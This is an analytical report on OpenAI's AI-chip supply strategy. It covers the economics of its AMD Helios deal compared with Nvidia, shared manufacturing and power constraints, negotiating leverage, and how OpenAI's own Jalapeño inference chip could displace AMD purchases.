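Nvidia may get a larger share of OpenAI's money than its share of the gigawatts suggests. Six gigawatts would bring AMD about $72 billion to $120 billion, while Nvidia expects roughly $600 billion from OpenAI. AMD would therefore get 11 to 17% of the two companies' combined revenue from OpenAI, although it would supply at least 27% of their combined gigawatts.

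Part of the gap comes from Nvidia's expectations for future hardware. Nvidia estimates that each generation of systems in the first 4.25 gigawatts at PORTS-Pike could contain 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, or $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. At the analyst firm Futurum's estimated price for a current Rubin rack, $3.5 million to $4 million for 72 GPUs, the same number of GPUs would cost $17 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt. AMD's later racks may also cost more, which would raise its share of the spending above 11 to 17%.

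### AMD as a fallback

AMD can be a useful fallback only if OpenAI has AMD chips when Nvidia falls short, software that runs well on them, and somewhere to put them. The software is the most encouraging of the three because coding agents have made it much easier to move models between chips, and OpenAI already has Helios racks for testing.

Getting extra chips at short notice would be harder. AMD is already short of supply, and every other Nvidia customer would be looking for chips at the same time, so OpenAI could rely only on what it had already reserved. Suppose it expected three gigawatts from Nvidia in a year and one from AMD, and Nvidia delivered only two. OpenAI would get three gigawatts instead of four, a shortfall of 25%. If it had ordered only the three from Nvidia, the shortfall would have been 33%. AMD's gigawatt makes the shortfall proportionally smaller, but it can't replace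 the missing Nvidia chips because OpenAI was already counting on it.

AMD may matter more to OpenAI for training than for inference, even though OpenAI will probably use its first Helios racks mostly for inference. OpenAI has several other options for answering users. Cerebras offers fast responses, Jalapeño is an inference chip, and OpenAI plans to use Trainium to serve Amazon's customers. It has far fewer options for training. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* notes that Jalapeño cannot train models and calls Nvidia "unchallenged" in that work. This fairly describes OpenAI's position, though not the whole industry, since Google trains its models on its own chips. Helios is also designed for training, so it could become OpenAI's main alternative to Nvidia if it proves reliable in runs that use thousands of chips.

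### The same factories, memory and power

A second supplier protects OpenAI best against problems that affect only the first. Nvidia's trouble with the memory for Rubin was one such problem, because Nvidia's own specifications caused the delay. Another would arise if Nvidia decided to send more of its chips to OpenAI's competitors.

Many other problems would affect AMD and Nvidia together. TSMC in Taiwan makes the main chips for both, so an earthquake or a war that stopped its factories would stop most of OpenAI's supply. OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, does not solve this because TSMC makes it too, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*.

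Ordinary shortages at TSMC would only partly affect Nvidia and AMD together. Nvidia's Rubin uses a 3-nanometre process, unlike the MI455X's computing pieces. A shortage of 3-nanometre capacity would therefore not directly limit the most important part of AMD's chip, but it would affect most of the supporting pieces, which AMD needs to finish an MI455X. Jalapeño also uses a 3-nanometre process, so it is more exposed than AMD's chip to competition with Nvidia for that capacity.

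TSMC makes the silicon for each accelerator, but other companies supply the stacks of fast memory, which only a few manufacturers make, and the substrate, which connects the chip to its circuit board. Specialists then package and test the part. In November, Su said AMD was working to secure wafers, substrates, advanced packaging and memory, Kovar reported.

Nvidia is committing billions of dollars to six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts, and reserving much of the new capacity through 2028, according to *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026). This could leave AMD with less capacity to buy when supplies are tight. Nvidia is also paying for new production lines, so it will not necessarily take capacity that AMD has now. But if demand for both companies' chips keeps rising, AMD will find it harder to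 increase its deliveries when OpenAI most wants an alternative to Nvidia.

Electricity is the most basic limit on both AMD and Nvidia deployments. The first 800 megawatts at PORTS-Pike can mostly use existing grid equipment, but OpenAI expects the rest to need new power plants and transmission lines. Buying from AMD does not get these built sooner. Spreading Helios racks over several smaller sites, as TensorWave plans to do, might help OpenAI find power more quickly, but it could do the same with Nvidia racks.

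Samsung may eventually offer OpenAI a way to rely less on TSMC. OpenAI has disclosed that it is working with Samsung on future chips, but not what Samsung will do. Ehsan points out that Samsung could supply the memory, make the chips or help design them. OpenAI would gain a second manufacturer only if Samsung made the chips.

### Bargaining power

OpenAI's deals with AMD and others have probably improved the terms it can get from suppliers, but there is no public evidence that Nvidia has cut its prices in response, and the prices in all these contracts are secret.

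Having an alternative supplier may not lower the price OpenAI pays Nvidia. Suppose Nvidia asks $20 billion for a gigawatt of chips, AMD offers the same computing power for $16 billion, and adapting its software to AMD's chips would cost OpenAI $1 billion. OpenAI should then refuse to pay Nvidia more than $17 billion. Nvidia would have to lower its price or lose the sale if it had no other buyer, but if another company will pay $20 billion, Nvidia can sell the chips to that company instead. OpenAI saves $3 billion on the gigawatt it buys from AMD and still pays full price for everything it buys from Nvidia.

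That was roughly the situation for most of 2026, but it would change if the reports of unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates turned out to be the start of a wider surplus. Nvidia would then have to compete for orders, which would make OpenAI's ability to move work to AMD much more valuable.

Suppliers have made concessions in other forms. AMD gave OpenAI the warrant. Gardizy and Pau reported in *OpenAI to Spend More Than $20 Billion on Cerebras Chips* that OpenAI will also receive warrants for a minority of Cerebras' shares, in a later deal meant to make it less dependent on Nvidia and possibly lower its costs. Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, $35 billion of it conditional, when OpenAI expanded its cloud contract. OpenAI can evidently get large concessions from companies that want to take business from Nvidia.

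It is hard to tell whether OpenAI can use the AMD deal to get a discount from Nvidia. Nvidia offered to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI two weeks before OpenAI announced the AMD deal, so it cannot have been responding to the announcement, though it may have known that OpenAI was talking to AMD. When Nvidia and OpenAI announced the investment, Altman said that no partner but Nvidia could work "at this kind of scale, at this kind of speed", according to Nvidia. A buyer does not usually say that about a supplier it is about to press for a discount, but a joint announcement gave him reason to praise Nvidia.

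The Ohio guarantee is better evidence. Nvidia says it gave the guarantee because AI labs grow faster than their credit ratings and cannot finance such large sites alone. That explains why OpenAI needed help, but not why Nvidia wanted exclusivity. Burke (2026), in *NVIDIA's Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI's Ohio Data Center*, treats the exclusivity as what Nvidia received for its support. Nvidia would have had little reason to ask for it if OpenAI had nothing else to install. By the time of the agreement, OpenAI had AMD's racks on order and a working chip of its own, which probably helped it get the guarantee.

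In exchange for that help, OpenAI gave up some of its future bargaining power. If Nvidia raises its prices after the campus opens, OpenAI cannot threaten to fill the guaranteed part with AMD's chips or its own. It could delay an upgrade or put new work elsewhere, but it would still owe rent on the building.

### OpenAI's own chip as a competitor to AMD

Jalapeño could take work from AMD as well as from Nvidia. It is designed for inference, which is probably the main use of OpenAI's first gigawatt of AMD chips. It will also ship in volume in 2027 and 2028, when OpenAI has to decide whether to buy a second and third gigawatt from AMD.

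The early results are good. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI said at the Hot Chips conference in August that Jalapeño produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as much output per kilowatt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems on three openly available models. It also answered 1.7 to 3.6 times faster. The main comparisons somewhat favored OpenAI because Nvidia's chips were not using a technique that predicts several tokens at once. When the GB300 used it, Jalapeño was at most about 1.5 times as efficient.

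OpenAI did not test Jalapeño against Vera Rubin or Helios, the systems it will be choosing between. Tan said the chip was comparable to Vera Rubin on OpenAI's own work and could run leading models at half the cost of a GPU. He sells the chip, so the cost claim needs independent confirmation. A lower cost is plausible, though, because OpenAI designed Jalapeño around its own models and left out features needed only for training.

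AMD's chips have two lasting advantages over Jalapeño. They can train models, and they are more flexible if OpenAI changes how its models work. Flexibility was the first thing OpenAI's engineers asked AMD for, and a chip built around today's language models could run later ones poorly. OpenAI says Jalapeño can run all large language models, including future ones, but the company cannot know what those models will need.

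Microsoft is expected to buy 40% of the Jalapeño chips, according to The Decoder, and has also ordered Helios racks that OpenAI may use. If OpenAI's work in Microsoft's cloud can run on either, Microsoft could buy fewer Helios racks as more Jalapeño chips arrive.

AMD would get some compensation because OpenAI chose AMD's EPYC CPUs as the hosts that prepare data and manage the accelerators in the first Jalapeño systems. OpenAI puts the total power needed for each Jalapeño at 1.18 kilowatts, so a gigawatt could supply about 847,000 chips. If each CPU served four chips, as in Helios, and cost $5,000 to $10,000, AMD would earn $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion per gigawatt, roughly a tenth of what it would earn from a gigawatt of Helios racks. OpenAI could choose another company's CPUs for later versions.

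Jalapeño could take more OpenAI business from Nvidia than from AMD, but OpenAI could cancel its AMD purchases more easily. It has no known obligation to buy AMD's last five gigawatts, whereas it needs Nvidia for training and will have a 20-year lease on a site reserved at least partly for Nvidia.

The warrant is AMD's main protection against OpenAI switching to its own chip, Jalapeño. If Jalapeño really halved the cost of a gigawatt that would otherwise bring AMD $12 billion to $20 billion, OpenAI would save $6 billion to $10 billion by using it. But OpenAI would also give up AMD shares worth almost $13 billion at the early November price of $484, assuming the warrant's tranches are equal. At the $165 price from just before the deal, those shares would be worth only about $4.4 billion, and Jalapeño would be the cheaper choice.
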